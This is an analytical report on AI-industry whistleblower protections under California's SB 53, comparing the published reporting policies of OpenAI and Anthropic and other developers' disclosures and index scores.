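The final law protects fewer people than the March text, but other changes broadened the protections and let those people report more kinds of problems, and to more people. The March text required more than 100 deaths or injuries, or the same $1 billion of damage, and did not mention contracts or reports to an employee's own manager. It protected reports of false statements about risk but not reports of other breaches, such as failing to follow a safety framework.

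Nobody has publicly admitted asking for the narrower definition. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who was involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the publicity whistleblowers might cause and the trade secrets they might reveal. Gandhi defended the result as a balance. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said the protections had been "winnowed down".

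Gandhi's account is the best available evidence of what the companies wanted, but their worry about secrets does not fully explain the change. The law already limited disclosures to authorities and people inside the company, who are unlikely to pass secrets to a competitor. More potential whistleblowers would also have meant more investigations and lawsuits, which may have mattered as much.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents. It praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" and said the requirements as a whole would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed. Wiener's spokesman said Anthropic had also given "technical assistance". A company that already had an internal reporting process could have supported the requirement with little extra work, and any rival without one would have had to set one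 up.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, opposed the bill unless it was amended. In a joint letter, they called the whistleblower section an unnecessary rewrite of the law for a single industry. They claimed that existing law already covered AI safety and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, but that act protects reports of fraud and securities violations. Their stronger argument was that special rules for one industry might confuse employers and staff, as the difference between the researcher and the product manager shows.

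### When the first figures are due

The Attorney General must send the governor and the legislature a report on covered employees' disclosures every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised totals for disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, and will not cover disclosures to managers or federal agencies. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' disclosures from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use such requests to obtain the 2026 disclosures before the totals appear.

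How useful the disclosures are will depend on who reads them. Bullock and Arnold recommended a designated state hotline or office for AI disclosures, with secure procedures for acting on them. SB 53 instead directs employees to the Attorney General's existing hotline, which takes calls about violations of any state or federal law. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, AIWI called it critical to give the hotline's staff the technical capacity to assess complex claims about AI.

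California's Justice Department expected to need eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, at about $2 million a year for all its work under SB 53. It told legislators that it could not cover the cost without extra funding. Without such staff, a hotline official might not be able to tell whether a researcher's pathogen results describe an emergency.

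## What do the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic provide, and what did SB 53 change in them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published whistleblower policies that say how they promise to handle employees' reports. A researcher may prefer to report inside her company first if she doubts that the Attorney General's staff could judge her test results. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The December policy covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 took effect between the two versions at each company. OpenAI's January policy was still on its website in July 2026, and neither company appears to have published a newer version.

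### OpenAI's policy of 2024

OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, before Vox first reported on the company's exit agreements in mid-May 2024. OpenAI (2026) now dates the hotline to April 2024; it had earlier said March. The written policy came five months after the Vox report.

In its policy, OpenAI (2024) invited staff to take concerns to their manager, the personnel department, any company lawyer or the Integrity Line hotline. It promised not to tolerate retaliation, even if a concern turned out to be unfounded. It also forbade staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the hotline anonymously.

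OpenAI handled each report according to how it classified it. Allegations of misconduct went to investigators, and some then went to the board's audit committee. Complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject.

OpenAI's policy listed breaches of safety policies among the concerns that staff could raise, but it mentioned investigations only for breaches of law, regulation or the employee handbook. If a researcher reported that a launch team had cut short the tests required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI decided that her complaint was really about the launch, it would send the complaint to the team she had reported. AIWI, which evaluated this version of the policy, criticised it for not making clear what would trigger an independent investigation.

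She might also never have learned the result. OpenAI offered feedback only case by case, and only to people who gave their name. In November 2025 the company confirmed that it had no timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving a report, in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey of AI developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

Another of OpenAI's survey answers overstated the protections in its policy. Asked whether the policy protected employees who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed, OpenAI chose the strongest option, "broadly protected under all listed conditions", and added a note that its policy protected disclosures to government agencies. The 2024 policy did not protect anyone who spoke to a journalist.

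### Two processes at OpenAI since January 2026

In the new policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as good-faith concerns that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report such a concern even if nobody has broken a rule, for example when a model helps fraudsters or the company's testing has a gap.

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a researcher at OpenAI finds and reports that a launch planned for 11 March has skipped a test that the Preparedness Framework requires. If OpenAI treats this as a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it by Wednesday. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then discusses the findings with the personnel department and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Barring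 extenuating circumstances, the researcher gets an update by 31 March. By then the model has been on the market for almost three weeks, because the policy doesn't delay a launch during an investigation.

However, OpenAI probably won't treat her report as one of misconduct. It gives "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI safety concern, and counts a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only when the breach is intentional. If the launch team misread the framework or forgot the test, the report goes to a different process.

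In that process, the Compliance team, which also runs the Integrity Line, reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may find that the company has already decided the matter properly and take the concern no further, or they may pass it to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risks, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

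OpenAI writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. If the researcher's managers had read her results, discussed them and launched anyway, the review could close without anyone deciding whether she was right.

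OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this design when the dispute is about whether a safeguard is strong enough. Its staff disagree about that in good faith, and an investigator who usually deals with fraud or harassment can't settle it. The policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent and after informed debate. But OpenAI didn't need to use a process designed for differences of opinion to handle questions of fact, such as whether the framework required a test and whether anyone ran it. An investigator could answer those within days.

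SB 53 may give the researcher a way around the problem. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, and OpenAI counts any breach of law, intentional or not, as misconduct. If OpenAI relies on the Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, she should write that the launch breaks SB 53 and name the test. A report that describes only her concern about the model would probably go to the safety review.

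If SB 53 covers an employee's anonymous report, OpenAI must give her monthly updates, whatever it calls its review. The law also requires OpenAI to share covered reports with its directors every quarter. In its policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the audit committee and that it takes safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

### The same complaint at Anthropic

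Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic can redact these reports, but an outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model that can automate AI research to a degree specified in the policy, and if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the risk.

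Suppose Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted report on such a model and commissions no outside review, and a researcher who has read the unredacted version thinks this breaks the RSP. Anthropic promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic staff can report anonymously through a tool made by NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines. Under the December 2025 policy, reports were to go to Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan's behaviour, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The current Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff go to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient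 must be a board member.

That last rule matters a lot because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves launches and interprets the RSP, so most complaints that a launch broke the RSP will concern the officer's own decision. The researcher should say so in her report, so that Anthropic can't easily treat it as a complaint about somebody else. Even then, the board member who receives it might be part of management. The RSP doesn't require the recipient to be independent of management, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has sat on the board.

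Anthropic commits to investigating every report promptly, correcting any problems it finds and documenting the result. This commitment is firmer than the one OpenAI makes for its safety review. Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. If Anthropic finds that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

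In the RSP, Anthropic does not commit to telling the person who made the report anything, and it sets no deadline for the investigation. An OpenAI employee who reports misconduct knows when to expect an update. The researcher at Anthropic would have to rely on the monthly updates required by SB 53, if the statute covers her report.

She may also lose on whether the report was significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees) judges that it is. If none of them does, Anthropic can answer that it was never obliged to commission the review.

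The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's reporting policy is useful for doubts of this kind. Anthropic (2026) released it to staff that month and to the public on 24 March. It adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might break the RSP, so the researcher could find out how Anthropic interprets the rule on redactions without accusing anyone.

### What falls outside Anthropic's published policy

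Anthropic's policy covers breaches of the RSP, so its scope depends on what the company commits to in the RSP. The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The rewrite also introduced public safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want to use its models to make biological weapons. If managers weakened those protections to make a product faster, the pathogen researcher could report a breach. If they kept the protections but her tests showed that a new model was still dangerous, she might have only a recommendation to cite. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would cover her in both cases, but OpenAI promises her less of an investigation.

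Anthropic hasn't published its policies for other kinds of wrongdoing. In the Future of Life Institute survey, it said staff could also report breaches of law, safety concerns that break no policy, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about its AI. OpenAI ticked all of these except misleading statements. Outsiders can check OpenAI's answers against its published policy, as with the question about journalists, but they have to take Anthropic's on trust.

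On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) describes three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel "specifically" for breaches of its commitments under the RSP. This description doesn't match SB 53 well. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and calls the RSP voluntary. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel that accepts reports of catastrophic danger and of breaches of the compliance framework, whether or not the RSP covers them.

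Anthropic may well accept such reports through the same NAVEX tool, under a policy it hasn't published. But a new employee who read only the public documents could conclude that she can't use the anonymous channel. Adding a sentence to the transparency page would prevent this mistake.

The split between the two frameworks also affects employees' legal protection. Anthropic's December policy described internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation, and AIWI asked which law it meant. A report that Anthropic had skipped a voluntary step in the RSP might fall outside SB 53. If Anthropic then punished the employee who made the report, she would have to show that the lapse also broke the compliance framework or made a public statement about risk misleading, or argue that Anthropic's description of her rights was binding.

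### Secrecy, former staff and contractors

Neither company lets staff take confidential information to the public. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and it prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in protected disclosures. It justifies the ban partly by saying that its technology is important to national security. Anthropic's promises in the RSP concern non-disparagement clauses and don't relax anyone's NDA.

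Those promises improve on what Anthropic offered in July 2024. The company now commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it still uses must allow people to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. But the commitment still covers only safety, and Anthropic can change it with the board's approval. The company amended the RSP four times between the February rewrite and July 2026.

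In its policy, OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including the media, as misconduct, and expects staff to report misconduct. Staff might therefore use the Integrity Line to report a colleague for leaking as well as to report a skipped test. OpenAI also counts taking documents outside the company's IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law". A researcher who wants copies of test results before she complains should first ask a lawyer whether that exception covers her.

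OpenAI's current policy lets employees report to the authorities without the company's consent, which the whistleblowers of 2024 had complained was required, and without giving it notice. The policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline and includes Congress among the outside authorities. It is unclear whether SB 53 protects a report to a member of Congress, so OpenAI's promise may go further than the law on this point.

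OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy applies to people who provide services to the company, and only its appendix for the European Union extends it to former employees. In November 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it protected current employees and contractors, and that former employees could still use some of the reporting channels. At least outside Europe, the policy's ban on retaliation doesn't clearly cover an engineer who resigns, criticises OpenAI and is then excluded from a tender offer. Anthropic's policy includes former employees, research partners and suppliers.

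OpenAI's policy gives contractors more protection than SB 53, which excludes them. The company promises not to retaliate against an outside tester who reports a dangerous model, for example. But it asks contractors to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A small testing firm may be reluctant to pass on such a report if OpenAI is its largest customer.

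OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is sensible, since reporting a concern shouldn't make anyone immune to criticism of her work. But a vindictive manager could use the exclusion to pass off retaliation as honest feedback. The company judges whether a bad review was honest under the policy, whereas a court would judge it in a lawsuit under SB 53.

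OpenAI's longer text also omits the earlier sentence that forbade staff to seek out anonymous reporters. It now states that OpenAI can't access data that would identify someone who uses the hotline anonymously. This protects reporters from the company better than the old ban did, but it doesn't stop a manager from guessing who they are from the details of a report. OpenAI also dropped its request that employees not investigate matters themselves, so a researcher who checks the test logs before reporting is now at less risk, as long as she is allowed to see them.

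### How AIWI assessed OpenAI

AIWI had given OpenAI's leaders 13 recommendations for improving its 2024 policy. In a preliminary assessment on 27 January 2026, AIWI found that the new version at least partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI had given the Compliance team the central role, created a separate category for safety concerns and set some deadlines. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but the only competing policy was Anthropic's, which AIWI called partial.

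The count doesn't separate recommendations that OpenAI met fully from those it met partly, and AIWI praised the safety category with reservations. AIWI couldn't tell whether the experts who review safety concerns work for OpenAI. The company's survey answers from two months earlier suggest that they usually do. OpenAI said then that it could consult internal AI experts and could also engage outside expertise without approval, but had no standing arrangement with outside consultants.

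AIWI also noted that an employee who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal it or take her concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance decides whether the committee hears of it. If she believes the company's leaders have pressed Compliance to close the review, she can write to a regulator, but the policy gives her no independent person inside the company to turn to.

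Another gap is that OpenAI doesn't promise to waive attorney–client privilege if an employee sues for retaliation. When a company's lawyers take part in an investigation, the company can often use this privilege to withhold its confidential communications with them from a court. The employee might need those records to prove that her managers knew about her report. Few companies would make that promise, but AIWI is right that withholding the records could badly weaken an employee's case.

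AIWI found four duties under SB 53 that OpenAI hadn't written into the policy:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation;
- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- notice to employees of their rights under the law;
- a separate process when a report concerns senior leaders.

As AIWI acknowledged, these omissions don't show that OpenAI is breaking the law, because SB 53 requires a company to do these things, not to describe them in a policy. A notice on the office wall would satisfy the third duty, though AIWI mistakenly combined the law's two options in describing an annual notice displayed at all times. OpenAI's check for conflicts of interest may cover part of the fourth duty.

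The omission of monthly updates from OpenAI's policy matters most to an employee. In the policy, OpenAI promises one update within 30 days. Someone who has read only the policy won't know that the law entitles her to monthly updates, and if an investigation lasts four months, she may take the silence to mean that OpenAI has dropped the case.

OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous channel, which AIWI took as a hopeful sign that the company might regard every employee as a covered employee under SB 53. A simpler explanation is that a company gains little by checking who is covered, since all employees can most likely use the channel to report breaches of law anyway, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A court would use the statute to decide who is a covered employee. A product manager who warns of a pathogen risk through the Integrity Line has OpenAI's promise not to retaliate, but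 probably not SB 53's right to sue.

### Which changes the law required

SB 53 required few of the changes in OpenAI's new policy, although the policy is dated eleven days after the law took effect and links to it.

| Change | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI names the Attorney General's hotline and SB 53 | Partly: it must tell covered employees their rights, but not in this policy |
| OpenAI acknowledges misconduct reports within 2 business days | No |
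| OpenAI gives an update within 30 days | Partly: the law requires monthly updates on the anonymous reports it covers |
| OpenAI creates a category for AI safety concerns, including those that break no rule | Partly: the channel must accept reports of catastrophic danger, but not of lesser harms |
| OpenAI checks for retaliation after closing certain cases | No |
| Anthropic updates its board quarterly on reports of RSP breaches | Only for reports that the law also covers |
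| Anthropic lets staff make informal inquiries | No |
| Anthropic limits non-disparagement clauses for public safety concerns | No: the law protects reports to authorities and inside the company |
| Both companies publish their policies | No |

The anonymous channels are missing from the table because both companies had them before SB 53. OpenAI's hotline was 20 months old when the law took effect. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already committed the company to a process for anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer. SB 53 legally requires both companies to keep these channels, which had been voluntary. It also requires them to provide updates and inform directors, but their published policies reflect these requirements only in part.

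OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received AIWI's findings. This is plausible, because a company facing a new law in January would have started work on its policy in the autumn, and several of AIWI's criticisms were obvious to anyone who read the old text. AIWI may still have influenced the revision. OpenAI discussed the findings with AIWI before publishing, and it had no timelines as late as November, when the Future of Life Institute asked about them. Without earlier drafts, nobody outside the company can tell which deadlines were in the revision before AIWI wrote.

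The Information described the new policy as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic, which had published its own less than a month earlier. Rivalry may have influenced when OpenAI published its policy, though a thirteen-page document with rules for several countries must have taken longer than that to write.

### Did Anthropic publish without pressure?

AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". Its founder, Karl Koch, made much the same point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but specified that there had been no direct pressure from regulators. OpenAI had published its policy after the uproar over its exit agreements. AIWI's claim about scandal is fair, because Anthropic's embarrassment over non-disparagement agreements was much smaller and almost a year and a half old when it published.

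The part about regulation is harder to accept. SB 53's duties on anonymous channels and notices to staff were about to take effect when AIWI reported on the policy on 18 December. The next day, Anthropic released its framework for complying with the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet set out such plans. A company preparing for a whistleblowing law has to review its reporting policy anyway, and publishing the result then takes little extra work.

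SB 53 may still have put pressure on Anthropic, even though the company endorsed it, because Anthropic hadn't welcomed every whistleblower protection. Transformer notes that it criticised the protections in SB 1047, which failed in 2024, even while backing the bill. The Information reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that they could expose trade secrets.

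People outside Anthropic had been asking it to publish its whistleblower policy for some time, which put some pressure on the company but had no legal force. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* announced that the company had "recently implemented" anonymous reporting, and readers asked it to publish the details. One suggested that an outside auditor could at least read the policy and publish a verdict. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began a public campaign for companies to release their policies. That November, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more soon.

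SB 53 probably explains when Anthropic published its whistleblower policy better than it explains why. The law doesn't require anyone to publish such a policy, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had released only parts of theirs or nothing at all when Anthropic published its own. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well its reporting system works and to submit it to internal and external reviews, which neither the law nor its rivals' example required. AIWI called this a first among frontier AI companies and hoped that regular figures would follow, such as how many people report, stay anonymous or suffer retaliation. Anthropic had already shared some information about the use of its reporting channel informally, in a review with METR, but neither it nor OpenAI has committed to publishing such figures regularly.

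## How far have Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others published whistleblower policies?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine large AI developers that had published a whistleblower policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba had made only fragments public, such as a code of conduct or a statement that a policy exists. DeepSeek and Z.ai had published nothing. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover policies published after that date.

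Suppose the pathogen researcher has job offers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She can read thirteen pages about how OpenAI would handle her concerns. She can also read Google's code of conduct, but she would have to join the company to see the internal policies behind it.

### What the campaign asked companies to publish

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in Washington on 30 July 2025. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral kept their whistleblowing policies private at the time. The campaign's signatories included Transparency International, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

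AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, sorts companies into three levels:

- **Level 0:** the company says it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives a hotline or an email address.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy itself, including who is protected, what they can report, who investigates and how long that takes.
- **Level 2:** it publishes evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many of the people who reported later left.

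AIWI asked every developer to reach at least Level 1. The levels measure only openness, so a company could publish a bad policy and still qualify.

AIWI's best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that employees are afraid to ask about them. One insider told AIWI, of the company's whistleblowing procedures, that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. An employee can read a public policy at home without revealing that she has something to report. AIWI doesn't say how many insiders it interviewed, so it's hard to tell how common this fear is.

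The evidence that publication benefits companies is weaker. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. But the study measured how much staff used internal channels, not whether firms published their whistleblower policies. The correlation may also exist because well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

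AIWI also argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblower policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, publish theirs. AIWI said in *Call on AI Companies*, the post announcing the campaign, that it had good reason to believe several AI companies' policies violated the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. It offered the details only in private messages, so readers can't check the claim without seeing the policies.

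### What reasons companies gave for secrecy

The Future of Life Institute asks developers in its surveys why they keep their whistleblower policies private. In July 2025 xAI answered, "Only applies to xAI employees". That doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't read the policy. In November xAI left the reason blank.

Google replied in November that it had a public policy, because its code of conduct was public and "several internal policies" covered whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute disagreed and recorded Google as having none. Meta told the institute in 2026 that all its staff could read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and that its public code of conduct summarised the policy.

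None of the companies claims in these answers that publication would do harm. They may have a reason they prefer not to give, which is that if they break a published policy, a dismissed employee or a journalist can quote it against them. SB 53 doesn't remove this incentive, because Google or xAI could comply fully without publishing their whistleblower policies.

### What outsiders can read

In its code of conduct, Google tells staff where they can raise concerns and promises not to retaliate against them for doing so. The code also covers the extended workforce, such as contractors. The institute had to rely on Google's survey answers to learn how the company investigates reports and how long investigations take.

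Outsiders can find Meta's code of conduct, harassment policy and hotline online. The code mentions the Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but doesn't link to it. Meta also told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, as well as breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its published plan for managing severe risks.

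Those last words closely follow SB 53, which had been in force for almost four months when the institute sent its survey on 20 April 2026. If the law applies to Meta, the company already needed an anonymous channel for such reports. Its existing hotline may have met that requirement, and the new protocol may only add detail. Under the protocol, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks Meta rushed a launch would therefore be reporting to an executive who may well have approved it.

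xAI has said that its employees have protections when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A researcher can't tell from this whether she may report a danger that is serious but a year away. Mistral, the French developer, says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel "for users", but hasn't released the policy.

In its code of ethics, Alibaba tells staff to report breaches of law or company rules to the Compliance Officer and promises not to retaliate. The institute found no policy at DeepSeek. Z.ai answered other parts of the institute's survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The institute cautions that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators differently.

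Microsoft isn't among the nine companies in the index, but the Future of Life Institute mentions it in passing, with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is very open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. Microsoft's example makes it harder for other technology companies to argue that this openness is impractical, although company-wide figures may reveal little about its AI teams.

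### How Google's private policy scored as well as OpenAI's public one

The institute judges whistleblowing on how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. It rates policy quality by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and the EU directive. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, quality control and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

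A panel of seven experts then uses this and other evidence to grade each company's governance. In 2026 the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades reflect each company's legal structure as well as its whistleblowing policies.

Google had not published a whistleblower policy when the Future of Life Institute assessed AI developers in November 2025, or when it did so again in the summer of 2026. In November 2025 the institute gave Google 4.9 for whistleblower policy quality, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

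Google could do this because publication barely affects the score. Only one of the 29 items concerns whether everyone covered by the policy can easily find it, and Google scored 2 on it. If Google had published its policy and scored 10, its total would have risen by only 0.2. The institute gets most of its other information about private policies from its survey, and acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

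The small gaps between the leaders' scores mean little. In 2026 the institute gave Google 10 for each of the four AI safety items but recorded their average as 9, apparently a figure left over from November. With the correct average of 10, Google would have scored 5.8 and ranked above Anthropic.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet Google's score rose by 0.7. Its mark for protecting confidentiality rose from 2 to 8, while its mark for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. The institute probably graded similar evidence differently.

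Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it hadn't done in November. Its mark for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8, although it was still developing its protocol for AI risks. Apart from the survey, the institute based Meta's score on its harassment policy, which was probably not written for reports of safety problems such as a skipped test.

AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. Google may have different rules there, and a fifth of the institute's score is for AI safety provisions, where Google does well. Still, such different results are a reason not to treat Google's 5.6 as settled. AIWI's campaign and the index also aren't independent of each other, because the institute signed the campaign and AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality.

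### How far to trust the survey answers

Anthropic's scores from the Future of Life Institute show what outsiders can learn from a published policy. In November 2025, before publishing its policy, Anthropic told the institute that it broadly protected staff who went to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels failed. The institute gave it 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. By the summer of 2026, the institute could read Anthropic's policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it cut that score to 0.

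Google had ticked the same answer but kept its 10. If the institute had cut Google's mark to 0 as well, Google's total would have been about 5.4, level with OpenAI's. A company that publishes a policy contradicting its survey answers can therefore lose points it would have kept by leaving the policy private.

Publishing a policy only helps if somebody reads it carefully. OpenAI's public policy didn't protect disclosures to journalists, but the institute still gave OpenAI a score of 10 for this item in November. It cut the score to 5 in the next edition.

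A Google employee might report a dangerous model, hear nothing for months, and then go to an accredited journalist because she read in the institute's survey report that Google broadly protects people who do this. If Google's internal policy doesn't offer that protection, she could be fired for a disclosure she thought was allowed.

In the November survey, Google said that its agreements limited only public disclosure, and that internal reports and reports to regulators were "explicitly unrestricted". But according to Andreas Kirsch, the lifetime clause in his British contract with Google made no exception for protected disclosures. If he is right, Google's survey answer was wrong for at least some staff.

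Google's 2025 answer may have been an honest description of its American contracts only. The institute's 2026 survey asks companies with regional policies to describe the one that covers most of their frontier AI staff, and Google may have followed the same rule in 2025. The institute couldn't have known this in the summer of 2026, when it raised Google's mark for protecting whistleblowers from such clauses to 9, up from 7. Kirsch's post appeared a few months later.

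xAI's answers changed so much between two surveys in 2025 that at least one set must have been wrong or soon out of date. In July xAI told the Future of Life Institute that management had to approve an investigation before it could begin, and that staff couldn't report anonymously. By November it told the Future of Life Institute that investigators could start on their own and hire outside experts without approval, and that anonymous reports were allowed.

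Other protections seemed to disappear in the same four months. In July xAI said its policy covered misleading statements about its AI and safety concerns that didn't involve breaking a rule, but in November it listed only breaches of law. It had also named dismissal and industry blacklisting among the forms of retaliation it prohibited, but later said its policy named none. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or two people may have filled in the form differently. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the institute graded it on its November answers.

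xAI staff did take one concern to the press that July. Insiders gave Business Insider documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. They worried about how the company might use the recordings. Nobody has shown that they would have used an anonymous internal channel if they had trusted one, but by xAI's own account at the time, it didn't offer one.

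A company may not follow even an accurate policy. The index's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. In 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but later fired her for "spreading false information", and dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally.

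Complaints of retaliation are weaker evidence than a case like that. The institute lists Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee in Britain, who said Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager. A judge dismissed all her claims, including the one about whistleblowing.

### Does any developer publish the number and outcome of reports?

None of the nine developers in the index publishes regular figures on its whistleblowing system, and all nine scored 0 for measuring how well the system works. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

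The number of reports means little without the outcomes. If a developer with 4,000 staff announces that it received three reports in a year, it may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. If it also disclosed that two of the three people who made the reports had left within six months, readers would have good reason to distrust the channel.

With so few reports, detailed figures might also reveal who made the reports. A company could avoid this by combining figures from several years or by asking all its staff whether they would feel safe reporting a concern. The institute suggests a similar test, an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

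The table shows what each developer had made public by 3 June 2026, with the institute's scores for policy quality out of 10.

| Developer | Is the policy public? | What outsiders can read | November 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for RSP breaches | Policy on RSP breaches; its general whistleblower policy is private | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
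| Google DeepMind | Fragments | Google's code of conduct and survey answers | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Fragments | Code of conduct, harassment policy, hotline and survey answers | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Fragments | A short statement on reports to government and survey answers from 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Fragments | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | Not assessed | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | Fragments | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
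| DeepSeek | No | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the institute | Not assessed | Not assessed |

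## What did OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers show about these protections?

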